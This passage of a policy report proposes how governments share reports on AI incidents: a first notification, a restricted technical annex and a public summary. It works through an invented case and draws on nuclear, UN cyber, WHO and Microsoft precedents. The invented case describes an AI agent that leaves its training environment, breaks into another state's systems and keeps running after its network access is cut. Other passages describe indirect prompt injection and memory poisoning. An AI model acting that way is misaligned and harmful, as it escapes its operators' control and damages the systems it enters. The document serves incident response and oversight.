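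Article 5(3) allows recipients to use the information without restriction unless the sender has provided it in confidence. An official who receives a report not marked confidential can therefore pass it to a hospital or a water company without asking first. An AI arrangement would do well to copy this default for protective steps. But the clause classes information only as restricted or unrestricted, and does not specify who inside the receiving government may read a confidential item.

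The Convention has a simple form of tiering. When the IAEA receives the first brief notice, it must immediately inform the treaty's members, its own member states, other countries that may be affected, and relevant international organisations. It promptly sends the more detailed information to any treaty member, IAEA member state or relevant organisation that asks for it. In the invented case, a body with the same duty would have alerted State C on the first day.

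The comparison with nuclear accidents has limits. Knowing the height and composition of a radioactive plume does not help anyone cause another accident, so the treaty could require detailed symptoms with little risk of copycats. Neighbouring countries can also measure radiation themselves, which makes an accident harder to hide. The treaty shows what governments were willing to promise, which may be more than they would send during a real accident. Article 5 also has no item for advice. Item (g) covers measures already taken or planned, so the recipient has to work out for itself what to do. Governments have radiation experts and long-standing emergency plans for this, but many have nothing similar for AI agents.

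### The UN template for cyber incidents

Cyber incidents have more in common with AI incidents, but governments have agreed on much less about what to write. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a chapter from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a UN working group created a worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents. The directory opened in May 2024 with contacts nominated by 92 countries. That July, the group asked the UN Secretariat to draft an optional message template for the contacts. The Secretariat shared an example in March 2025, but the permanent UN forum that took over the work in 2026 has not yet agreed on a standard version.

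The discussions give some idea of what such a template might contain. In a draft for the directory, the working group's chair, the Singaporean diplomat Gafoor, proposed that templates indicate the technical data and the nature of the request, and remain usable when some information is missing (*Letter from OEWG Chair 28 February 2023*, 2023). *Agenda item 5*, Digital Watch's summary of one of the group's meetings, reports that Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia suggested elements such as contact information, roles and responsibilities, and preferred communication channels. These details help a message reach the right people, but a recipient who had only these details would not know what to search for.

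In July 2025 the final report of the United Nations working group noted the Secretariat's example but did not adopt it as a standard. Countries wanted the use of templates to be flexible and voluntary so that forms would not hinder them in urgent situations. They also proposed more guidance on what contacts might tell each other, and stressed that technical requests should be factual and objective. The group's 2023 progress report had listed information sharing during urgent incidents as a voluntary proposal, among ideas with varying support.

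This precedent offers little guidance on what a report should contain, but the worry about urgent situations is reasonable. If a duty officer has to fill in every box before sending a message, the form delays the warning. An AI arrangement should therefore accept a telephone call or a two-line message as the first notification, and use the form for the written report that follows.

The word "request" in Gafoor's draft is also useful. The sender of a notification usually needs something back, such as records that only the victim holds, so the government report should have a place to ask for it.

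The working group also failed to agree on vocabulary. According to Dominioni, a few countries wanted a shared glossary of technical terms, while others said it would take too long and fail. The group settled for inviting countries to share their own views on what terms mean. AI has even more contested terms, including "loss of control" and "AI incident" itself. Until governments agree on these, a report can avoid most misunderstandings by describing what happened. "The agent signed in to 40 accounts between 01:00 and 10:00" will be clearer in translation than "a loss-of-control incident occurred".

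### Forms written for AI incidents

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, has 29 criteria. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with draft reporting templates from the European Commission and proposals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The Commission, the OECD and CSET differ most in what they ask about causes. The Commission expects a series of reports, so the first covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final one gives the definite root cause. The OECD and CSET ask for a detailed cause from the start. For example, the OECD asks whether the AI system caused the harm directly or contributed to it, offers categories such as misuse and human error, and lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

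The forms also differ in which details of the AI system they cover. The Commission asks for the exact product, down to the software version. CSET asks for technical documents such as model cards. The OECD focuses more on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems were interacting. It also asks which groups the incident affected, with options such as children, trade unions and businesses.

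Most of this information is for people who will study many incidents later. Categories of harm and affected groups help an analyst compare a chatbot failure in Brazil with one in Japan, but they are of very little use to a foreign ministry with an unfamiliar agent in its network. The OECD's question about several interacting systems is an exception, because the recipient may learn from the answer that stopping one agent will not stop the activity.

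The OECD's definition of an incident would also cause problems in an urgent channel, because it requires that harm has already happened, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. At hour 0 in the invented case, State A does not know whether the agent damaged anything. It should be able to send a report without first deciding whether the event meets the definition. State A can apply the OECD's criteria in a later report, when doing so will be easier.

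Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles of their own for incident reports:

- Iterative: each report says whether it is an initial, follow-up or final one, and a shared identification number links them.
- Pragmatic: the initial report asks only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, and more technical detail follows if necessary.
- Epistemically transparent: reporters mark what they enter as known, estimated or unknown.
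- Unambiguous: the wording of each question is precise and helps the reporter find the relevant information.
- Analysable: software can read the report, so that others can sort and compare incidents.

The principles are for reports to an outside body, which would issue the identification number. Two governments have no such body between them, so the sender should choose the number and keep using it. When investigators in the invented case connect the activity to State C at hour 60, everyone can tell from the number that this is the same incident.

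The fifth principle is meant for research, but it also has an immediate use. If State A sends the 40 account names as a photograph of a screen, someone in State B has to type them out. A plain data file lets State B begin searching at once.

The template that accompanies the principles separates observation from explanation, much like the division between symptom and mechanism. Reporters use one field to describe what the system did or failed to do, with instructions to avoid causal explanations, and give suspected causes in a later section. A government can therefore send the description while engineers are still arguing about the cause. However, the initial form has no field for what a recipient should do to protect itself.

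### Known, estimated or unknown

The marks for uncertainty are the most useful part of the proposal for a government report. Without them, the recipient can't easily tell whether a field is empty because the sender doesn't know the answer, is hiding it, or forgot the question. An entry of "unknown" at least rules out forgetting, and it commits the sender to a statement that others can check later.

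Marking figures as "known" or "estimated" also lets a sender give an early estimate without appearing to change its story when it revises the figure. Suppose State A reports that the activity lasted 9 hours and later finds that it lasted 14. State B can treat the change as an ordinary correction if the first report marked the figure as estimated, but may suspect a cover-up if the report marked it as known.

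The template by Sidhu and colleagues puts these marks beside dates, the number of people affected and economic damage. A government report should use them for every factual entry, including descriptions in words, and should also give the source, because most of the facts come from a company. If a government marks a developer's claim as "known", it vouches for something it may not have checked. A stricter rule would reserve "known" for facts that someone has confirmed in records, and would require the report to name those records.

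A report should also distinguish between finding no evidence of harm and finding that no harm occurred. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had no evidence its model had reached patient records. How reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was. A government report could list the result of the search as "known" and the impact as "unknown". The two entries should be next to each other, because officials under pressure tend to shorten "we have found no evidence of copying" to "nothing was copied".

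Dates need the same treatment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the "end date" in the Commission's form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For an intrusion, a report should give separate times for the last observed activity, when the developer stopped the agent, and when the victim closed the way in. An agent can be inactive for hours before someone stops it, and the passwords it stole may still work long afterwards.

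### The minimum actionable content

The Convention, the UN discussions and the AI forms overlap enough to support a short list of what a recipient needs. To check whether it is affected, it needs the hours of the activity, the type of system involved and signs to search for. To protect itself, it needs to know what harm has occurred, whether the activity is continuing and what steps to take now. It also needs to know which entries are uncertain, who will answer questions and when to expect the next report.

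The list omits items such as a severity score, a category of harm and a model card, as well as a full explanation of the cause. These may all be worth having, but a recipient can start work without them. Advice on protective steps is on the list, although neither Article 5 nor the template by Sidhu and colleagues includes it, because many recipients have no one to ask for it and the sender can ask the developer.

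A sender can check a draft by asking a colleague who knows nothing about the incident to read it and say what they would do in the next hour. The draft contains enough if the colleague can name a system to search and something to search for without having to call the sender.

### A first report for the invented incident

The report below is State A's first notification to State B in the invented case, with some details added to complete it. Hour 0, when the developer told State A's government about the incident, is 14:00 on 3 March. State A sends the report three hours later. All times are in UTC.

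| Entry | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Incident A-1, initial report. From the contact point of State A to the contact point of State B. Sent 3 March, 17:00. | |
| Use | State A provides this report in confidence. State B may share it with the statistics agency and with the teams that protect government networks. | |
| What happened | An AI agent belonging to a developer in State A entered the computer systems of State B's statistics agency without permission. | Known, from the developer's records |
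| When | The developer has found activity from 01:00 to 10:00 on 3 March. | Known, from the developer's records |
| Earlier activity | The developer is still searching its older records. | Unknown |
| What to look for | Sign-ins to the 40 accounts in attachment 1, coming from the network addresses in attachment 2. In several cases one address signed in to many accounts within a few minutes. | Known, from the developer's records |
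| Origin of the accounts | The agent may have created the accounts or taken over existing ones. | Unknown |
| Is it continuing? | The developer stopped the training run at 13:30 and has seen no activity since 10:00. | Known, from the developer's records |
| Remaining access | The agent may have left programs or working passwords behind. | Unknown |
| Harm | The agent opened files at the agency. State A does not know whether it copied, changed or deleted any. | Opening of files: known. Other harm: unknown |
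| Other countries | The developer has not finished checking whether the agent entered systems elsewhere. | Unknown |
| Cause | The agent may have acted without outside direction, or someone outside the company may have taken control of it. | Unknown |
| State A's own role | The developer says it was running the agent for internal training only. The contact point knows of no government order for this activity and is checking with other ministries. | Estimated |
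| What to do now | 1. Save the agency's access records from 1 March onwards. 2. Lock the 40 accounts and end any open sessions. 3. Compare important data with a copy made before 1 March, and delay publishing statistics that depend on it. 4. Search other government networks for the addresses in attachment 2. 5. Discuss this report by telephone, because the agent may have had access to the agency's email. | Advice |
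| Request | Please tell State A if your records show activity outside these hours or from other addresses. | |
| Contact | Duty officer, State A: telephone number in attachment 3, answered day and night. | |
| Next report | By 14:00 on 4 March. State A will write sooner if it finds another affected country or if the activity resumes. | |

The report leaves out the unreleased model's name, the results of any tests of its abilities, the agent's instructions, and the full record of the agent's actions. State B would do nothing differently tonight if it had these details, and reviewers can read them later in the annex.

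Saving records comes first because the other steps may destroy evidence and many systems delete old records automatically. EU law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, warns that this period may end before anyone notices a gradual compromise. It also notes that clocks on different computers in the same system can disagree. If the agency's clock is ten minutes slow, a narrow search could miss the first sign-ins, so State B should search somewhat beyond the stated hours.

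The entry on State A's own role is the hardest to write. Three hours in, a contact point can't yet say that the intrusion was an accident, and may not know what its own country's intelligence services have been doing. A diplomat will be uncomfortable signing a report that marks this entry "estimated". But if State A marks it "known" and later has to withdraw it, State B will have less reason to believe the rest of the report.

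State A can also send a shorter alert to the other contact points on its list. It would omit the agency's name and the 40 accounts, which only State B can use. It would keep the hours, the network addresses, the pattern of many sign-ins from one address, and the advice to save records and search for those addresses. State C could then begin searching 57 hours before investigators find the connection. Some governments would spend an evening searching and find nothing. Because so many people would read the alert, State A should also assume that news of the incident will soon reach the press.

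### When the recipient also needs the mechanism

The sample report describes what State B should look for but not how the agent got in. One objection is that this leaves State B unable to contain the harm. State B can lock the 40 accounts, but if the agent entered through a flaw in the agency's software, someone else can still use that flaw.

At hour 3 State A has no explanation to give, so fuller disclosure would not help. State B can still contain the harm crudely by disconnecting the agency's systems until someone finds the cause. That is acceptable for a statistics agency, which can be offline for a few days with only some late publications, but not for a hospital or a payment network. The objection is therefore stronger when the victim can't go offline. Once State A knows how the agent got in, it should tell the agency directly, without waiting for the annex's readers to finish their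 review.

The objection also holds when the recipient runs the same AI system as the victim. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read (indirect prompt injection), or plant false information in an agent's memory. Another organisation whose agent reads the same page is then in danger, although its records may contain nothing unusual until the agent acts. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent's security incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning, tool use, memory reads and interactions with other systems. Two agents that read the same hidden instruction may therefore act differently, and a list of signs from the first victim could completely fail to reveal the attack on the second.

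Pustozerova and colleagues would collect the agent's memory, tools, permissions, level of autonomy and messages, among much else, to describe such an incident fully. Some of the 23 experts they drew on warned that reports this detailed could themselves leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system, so sending every detail to every contact point would be a poor idea. A recipient usually needs only the part of the mechanism it can act on, such as "stop your agents from reading this page" or "turn off this tool in versions before 4.2". One line of that kind belongs in the government report, and the trajectory can go in the annex.

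Signs also lose their value quickly when an agent is still active and can change its methods. By the time State B has locked 40 accounts, the agent may be using 40 others. The report then has to describe habits that persist, such as looking for passwords in configuration files. This description would help an imitator more than a list of accounts would, so State A should send it only to the teams defending networks, and soon enough for them to use it.

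When a model's weights are stolen, a recipient may have no signs to search for. The thief could run the model on private computers and leave no trace in any other country until the first attack. Knowing what the model can do would help other governments prepare, but the sorting test normally keeps that information out of the government report. A broad description could be enough, such as "able to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help". Governments could then patch their systems faster and watch for attacks of that type, while the test results stayed in the annex.

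In all these cases, the added line reveals something. A skilled reader can learn from an instruction to turn off a tool that the tool has a flaw, much as the PHP fixes showed attackers where to look. The sender can lower the risk of misuse by having the tool's maker prepare a repair first, but only if the harm is spreading slowly enough to wait. If the attack is under way, the people most likely to misuse the instruction may already know about the flaw, so the sender should include the line.

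## Preparing the technical annex and choosing who may read it

The technical annex contains the evidence that State A left out of its first report and what investigators have since learned about the cause. Its readers check State A's account on behalf of their own officials.

The annex must give a competent reader enough information to disagree with the sender. If it only repeats the sender's conclusions in more technical language, the reader has nothing to check, and officials learn no more than they did from the government report.

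### What the annex contains

The annex is mostly evidence from the record of the agent's actions and from the sign-in and network records of the systems it touched. Each file needs a source, a note of any known clock error, and a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). A reader who later sees the original can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has edited it.

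The sender can include only what the developer kept. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the British-American research organisation GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. Europe already has some rules of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause of a serious incident, and keep the documents for at least five years. If the developer has signed the code, European authorities may already hold much of what an annex needs.

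The annex must also identify the agent, not only the model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one model plus the software that gives it tools. The same model can behave differently with other tools, so the annex should cover the model's version or stage of training, the surrounding software, and the agent's permissions and task. An unreleased model can have a code name, as long as the sender keeps using the same one.

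The sender should set out the competing explanations for the suspected mechanism and the evidence for and against each. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If the agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page, they count its actions as instructed. State B's experts need to tell these cases apart because both require a change to the model or its controls, but an attack also requires a search for the attacker. They can do this only if they see the operator's instructions and whatever the agent read before it changed course.

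Investigators will usually try to make the agent repeat the behaviour. The annex should give the number of attempts, the settings and how often the behaviour recurred, since an agent may do something once and not in the next ten runs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to document their methods, the exact configuration they tested and the uncertainty of the results, and to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. Test questions, for example, lose their value once developers can train models on them. Results unrelated to the incident, such as the model's scores in biology, can stay with the developer.

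The annex should also list the fixes that engineers tried, including those that failed. For example, if the agent kept operating after engineers cut its network access, the reader learns something about the mechanism behind the incident, and other developers can avoid relying on the same fix.

### What stays out even of the annex

The annex should leave out the model's weights, because nobody needs them to judge an account of an incident and a government that sends them gives the model away permanently. It should also leave out working instructions for repeating the harm, including the exact commands that gave access to a server, the hidden text that triggered the agent's behavior and, if the incident involved a biological or chemical weapon, the model's answer. Passwords that still work and personal data from the victim's files should also be left out.

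Raw records are full of dangerous commands. Someone has to replace each one with a description of its purpose, keeping the time and order of the commands. This can take days, and it gives the sender a chance to hide something embarrassing. The editor should mark every replacement, and the annex should end with a list of what the sender withheld and why.

One way for a reader to check a mechanism without seeing the steps is to watch a demonstration. The reader chooses the settings, and the developer's engineers run the agent against an isolated copy of the affected system. The reader still has to trust that the engineers are running the same model. Recording a fingerprint of the model file in the annex helps with this, if the reader can watch the engineers compute it again at the demonstration.

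The owner of a broken system still gets the exact steps, directly from the sender.

### Choosing the readers

The delays in this table are rough estimates for an incident that has already begun.

| Way of choosing readers | Delay | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names exchanged in advance | Minutes to hours | The sender has checked everyone before it has a secret to lose | The person may have changed jobs or know the wrong subject |
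| Staff of national AI institutes | Hours, if the institutes already work together | The annex stays with public bodies that test models | Many countries have no institute |
| Security-cleared experts | Hours if already cleared, otherwise months | Readers risk legal penalties for leaks | The clearance comes from the reader's own government |
| Specialists admitted for one incident | A day or more | Each person sees one case only | Little time to check for conflicts of interest |

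The best starting point is to exchange lists of the experts who may read the annex before any incident, when it is easier for either side to object to a name. If State A rejects an expert in a quiet month, State B proposes someone else, but a rejection during an incident will make State B wonder what State A is hiding. The lists need to include deputies and be checked every few months.

Security clearance works well between allies that recognise each other's vetting. It is less useful between rivals, because a clearance from State B shows only that State B trusts the expert. That does not reassure State A if State B is the government it worries about. Requiring clearance also excludes many of the academics and company engineers who understand the newest agents best.

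A sensible arrangement would be a standing list of perhaps five to ten readers per country and a rule for admitting others within a day, since no list will cover every subject. If an agent has altered a hospital laboratory's records, for example, the readers may need someone who knows the laboratory's software. That person can sign the terms, declare any work for a competing developer and read only the relevant part of the annex.

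The staff of AI institutes are obvious candidates for the standing lists, and the institutes already have a network. It was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator.

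The network now shares methods more than findings. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of a meeting in Seoul, describes the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, demonstrations of testing tools, and discussion of unsolved problems in testing agents. It does not mention any exchange of incident reports. This work still prepares people to read annexes, because experts who agree on how to run a test will spend less time arguing over its results. But the network can't supply readers for both sides of a US-China channel, because China is not a member. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

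Singapore's proposed reporting pilot might eventually add the missing exchange. The pilot would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said expert-level talks would follow, but nobody has set a timetable.

### Document, reading room or briefing

Sending the annex as an encrypted document takes minutes. The reader can search it with familiar tools and compare it with their own government's records, which is the most thorough kind of check. But the sender can't get the document back or control copies of it. Making each copy slightly different can help trace a leak, but won't prevent one.

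In a supervised reading room, the reader views the annex on a host-controlled computer and leaves without any files. The room can be in an embassy or an AI institute. Travel and preparation take at least a day, often several. The room protects bulky material best, since a person can remember the idea behind an attack but not 10,000 lines of records.

A reading room can also reveal the reader's concerns to the host. If State B's expert searches the records for the name of a tax system, the host learns that State B may be worried about that system. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a similar problem in outside testing of companies' models, arguing that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do and that current methods protect evaluators poorly. The host could agree not to record searches, but State B would struggle to verify this.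 A room in a third country that both governments trust would be safer, if they can agree on one.

An oral briefing takes an hour or two once the engineers are free. The recipient can ask questions, and the sender can describe something too dangerous to write down. A briefing is the best choice for the first days, when a written account would be out of date by evening. But the recipient hears about the evidence without seeing it, and interpreters and memory add errors, so an official should not treat a briefing as confirmation of the sender's account.

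The sender can combine these methods. It might brief the readers early, send the timeline and the list of fixes as a document, and keep the agent's full record in the reading room. Splitting the annex into parts makes this easier, because each part can have its own readers and form of access.

### What readers may do with the annex

Choosing trustworthy readers leaves open what they may use the information for. An expert could keep an annex secret and still use it to help a company at home build a better model. The Frontier Model Forum has dealt with this problem among competing companies. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety information, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since taken part in a pilot.

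The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action. An agent that leaves its training environment unprompted fits these categories awkwardly. Nobody attacked the model, so the event is not a threat in the Forum's sense. However, the weakness in the safeguards might count as a vulnerability, and the model's autonomy as a capability of concern.

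Recipients of information shared through the Forum may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection, evaluating models and repairing their own systems. An annex should have a similar list. It could allow readers to use the annex to protect systems, test similar agents and advise their governments, and forbid them to use it to develop models, plan attacks or negotiate trade. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples, and its published list of permitted uses includes no penalty for violations. Between governments, loss of access may be the only penalty available.

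The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to regulators. It would therefore be better not to give the annex to a regulator who would then have to open a case against the developer.

### How nuclear regulators share with rivals

Governments that distrust each other have shared detailed reports about faults in nuclear power plants for more than forty years. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which collects reports on events that matter for safety, including near misses. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) lists 35 participating countries, among them the United States, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear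 Installations* lists 37 in 2022.

Reporting is voluntary. A coordinator in each country decides which events would interest the others and submits a report explaining what happened, the causes and consequences, the corrective actions and the lessons. The IAEA keeps the reports in a database closed to the public and gives users passwords according to their need to know. NEA and IAEA argue that this restriction encourages openness, including about details of incidents. They offer no measurements, but the list of members gives their claim some support.

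The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* set out the system's original rules, which had two levels of secrecy. Most reports were "Restricted", so each receiving authority could pass them on within its own country for official purposes. If the reporting country asked for a report to be "Confidential", it went only to organisations or people on an agreed list, who needed that country's permission to share it further. An AI annex could use "Restricted" for lessons and fixes, and "Confidential" for evidence.

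Two smaller rules are also worth copying. When one participant asked for more information about an incident, the secretariat sent the answer to all participants, so none gained a private advantage. A country with no nuclear plants could read the reports if it promised to report incidents at any plants it later had. Similarly, a country with no leading AI developer could be given access to annexes if it promised to report incidents once it had one.

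The IRS is a system for learning, so it is slow. It allows a month for a short preliminary report even when the information is time-sensitive. Participants submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, a little more than two per country per year. Despite these reports, NEA and IAEA found that events similar to earlier ones kept happening, apparently because corrective actions had not always worked. Readers of an AI annex should therefore be required to write something for their own governments, such as a one-page recommendation that names the systems to change.

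The incentives differ too. Countries with similar reactors gain from knowing about each other's faults, and a report about a worn pump reveals little that is sensitive. A report about an AI agent may reveal a commercial advantage or a way to attack someone. The IRS is good evidence that rivals will share the causes of incidents when secrecy protects them from embarrassment, but weaker evidence that they will share information a reader could use in an attack.

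### How Microsoft reduced access after a suspected leak

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security companies about flaws in Microsoft products before the public hears of them, so that those companies can prepare protections. Members could also receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Red Hot Cyber (2025) put the membership at about 100 companies, a dozen of them Chinese.

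In 2025 the programme warned members about a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said the warnings went out on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. On 19 July Microsoft announced that attackers were exploiting SharePoint flaws on servers that organisations run themselves. Red Hot Cyber reported more than 400 compromised systems in North America, Europe and Asia, including some at government agencies.

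Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the warnings to build the attacks. Most of the attack traffic came from China, which added to the suspicion, but attackers can also find flaws on their own. Microsoft investigated a possible leak and declined to name a suspect.

Microsoft then changed the terms. The change became public on 20 August, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that it had taken place in July. A Microsoft spokesperson, David Cuddy, said it applied to members in countries where companies must tell the government about software flaws. China is one such country. Windows Central reported that members there would no longer get proof-of-concept code. Instead, they would get "a more general written description" when Microsoft released the fixes.

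The firms therefore lost both the working code and the head start. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, overstates the change in its title, since the firms still receive a description. In 2012, Microsoft had gone further and expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, for disclosing proof-of-concept code.

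The change in 2025 is a useful precedent because Microsoft did not have to prove who had leaked. It reduced access according to a rule about members' legal duties and continued to tell them about flaws. A government that suspects a leak could likewise suspend the other country's access to the annex while its contact point continues to send government reports. The suspended country could still use those reports to defend itself, and the two governments would still have a channel for discussing the suspected leak.

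The rule disadvantages companies that did nothing wrong. A security firm that receives a general description on the day of the fix has to begin work just as attackers start comparing the old code with the new. Its customers have weaker protection in the meantime, and some of them may be foreign companies with offices in China.

A country that loses access to the annex should still receive the government report as early as everyone else. An AI arrangement should not copy Microsoft on this point. Delaying a warning about an unrepaired software flaw makes some sense, because attackers can learn where to look from even a vague description. But in many AI incidents the harm is already under way, and the recipient needs to know the symptoms immediately.

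The case also suggests two precautions. Before accepting a name for the standing list, the sender should ask whether any law requires that person to pass on what they learn. A personal promise of secrecy means little if the reader's government can demand the contents. The sender should also record who saw which part and when. This record might help a great deal in tracing a leak among six readers, but it would help very little in a programme with about 100 members.

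### The annex for the invented incident

State A prepares the first edition after hour 60, when investigators have connected the activity to State C. They have two explanations but can't yet choose between them. The readers are two experts from State B's standing list, two from State C's, and a specialist in the statistics agency's database software, whom State A has admitted for this incident.

| Part | Contents | Access |
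|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms | Names of the readers, permitted uses, where to send questions. Answers go to every reader of the part concerned. | Sent document |
| 2. Competing explanations | The agent acted without instructions, or an outsider directed it. Evidence for and against each, and what would settle the matter. | Sent document |
| 3. Timeline | Every known event up to hour 60, in UTC, with the source and clock error for each. | Sent document |
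| 4. The agent | Code name and stage of training of the model; its software, tools, permissions and task. | Reading room |
| 5. Record of actions | What the agent read and did, with dangerous commands replaced by descriptions and passwords removed. Fingerprints of the original files. | Reading room |
| 6. Records from State B | Sign-in records for the 40 accounts, and the agency's list of opened files. State B is the originator. | Reading room; State C's readers only if State B agrees |
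| 7. Way in | The type of flaw or stolen access that investigators suspect, without working steps. The agency receives any steps it needs for repairs directly. | Oral briefing |
| 8. Link to State C | The signs that connect the two intrusions, and how confident investigators are. | Sent document, without details from State B's records unless State B agrees |
| 9. Attempts to reproduce it | Number of runs, settings, and how often the agent tried to leave its environment. No test questions. | Reading room, with a demonstration on request |
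| 10. Fixes | What the developer and the agency tried, including what failed, and who checked the results. | Sent document |
| 11. Withheld items | Weights, working steps, personal data and unrelated test results, with the reason for each. | Sent document |
| 12. Open questions | What investigators still need, including records that only State B or State C holds. | Sent document |

If State A later suspects that one of State B's readers has leaked the record of actions, it can close parts 4, 5, 7 and 9 to both readers and keep sending the rest. Withholding part 6 would have little effect, because State B supplied those records and has its own copies.

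## Writing the public summary

In the invented case, five people may read the technical annex, while the public summary is open to anyone, including journalists, foreign governments, would-be imitators and the people whose records the agent opened. The summary is the shortest of the three versions but the hardest to correct, because news stories will keep repeating the first edition after the government has revised it.

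### What readers need from the summary

Most readers want to know whether the incident affects them. The summary should describe the people at risk as narrowly as it safely can, for example "people who answered State B's household survey", and tell them what to do. If there is nothing to do, the summary should make that clear, because worried people may otherwise call a hospital that is busy restoring its systems.

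Outside researchers need facts they can compare with their own records, such as the date, the type of system, the scale of the activity and the developer's name. A government can also publish the annex's digital fingerprint, so that anyone can check the text for changes if the annex later becomes public.

The summary must also agree with the restricted versions. It can leave things out, but an expert who has read the annex should find nothing false or misleading in it. For example, the summary should not say "The agent took no data" if the government report lists data copying as unknown. The simplest safeguard is to cut and reword the government report, keeping the same reference number. When a fact changes, the sender should correct every version on the same day.

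### Two channels for disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) already issues restricted and public versions of the same news under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. Each country has a National Focal Point, an office WHO can reach at any hour, which does much the same job as a contact point for AI incidents.

The restricted version appears on the Event Information Site, which WHO has run since 2007. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) reports that only the focal points, authorised WHO staff and some intergovernmental organisations can read it. A posting briefly describes the outbreak and the response, summarises WHO's risk assessment, and advises governments.

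The public version is called Disease Outbreak News. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes how WHO staff produce it. They normally post on the restricted site first, then draft the public report from that posting, leaving out some of the information. Specialists and communications staff comment on the draft, and a senior epidemiologist approves it. WHO may tell the affected country that a public report is coming. If staff later find an error, they correct the page and publish a notice of the correction.

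The first of these WHO reports, in 1996, was a single paragraph about cholera in Burundi. The reports now have seven sections, including a risk assessment and advice. They open with a short "situation at a glance", which WHO added after a 2019 review that included journalists and outside health professionals. The main readers are health workers, experts and the media, so most reports are too technical for the general public. A public summary of an AI incident could use a similar layout, with a few plain sentences at the top and details for researchers below.

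Checking facts with the people handling an outbreak can delay publication, so WHO uses press conferences and social media for urgent news while a report is still being prepared. The restricted channel can be quick. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* found that the median time between a report and its posting on the restricted site was 1.62 days in WHO's Western Pacific region.

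### The conditions in Article 11

Article 11 of the Regulations governs what WHO may pass on. The current text, which has applied since September 2025, is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The current text covers 182 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*; older versions still bind the other 14.

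Under the first paragraph, WHO must send governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. The second paragraph limits this sharing when the information comes from a country's own notification or consultation, or from its report of a risk abroad. WHO may use this information to check and assess the event and to offer help, but may not make the information generally available to other governments unless the country agrees or at least one of the conditions in this table is met.

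| Condition in Article 11(2) | Possible equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| (a) WHO has formally determined that the event is an international emergency | A body that governments have chosen in advance declares an emergency |
| (b) WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally | Investigators confirm the same agent or attack in a second country |
| (c)(i) Measures against international spread are unlikely to work because of the nature of the disease or its carrier | Thousands of people have downloaded a harmful model, so nobody can recall it |
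| (c)(ii) The country lacks the capacity to prevent further spread | Neither the developer nor its government can stop an agent that is still active |
| (d) The movement of travellers or goods that may carry the infection calls for immediate international measures | A software update containing the harmful code is already reaching users in many countries |

This would be a poor rule for warnings between governments about AI. In the invented case, condition (b) is met only at hour 60, so State C might get no warning before then. The immediate alert in the nuclear accident convention is a better model.

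The third paragraph requires WHO to consult the affected country before releasing information. The country can object but has no veto. The 2024 amendments also strengthened a related rule in Article 10, which applies when a country refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event. If the risk is great enough, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other governments, where the old text had "may".

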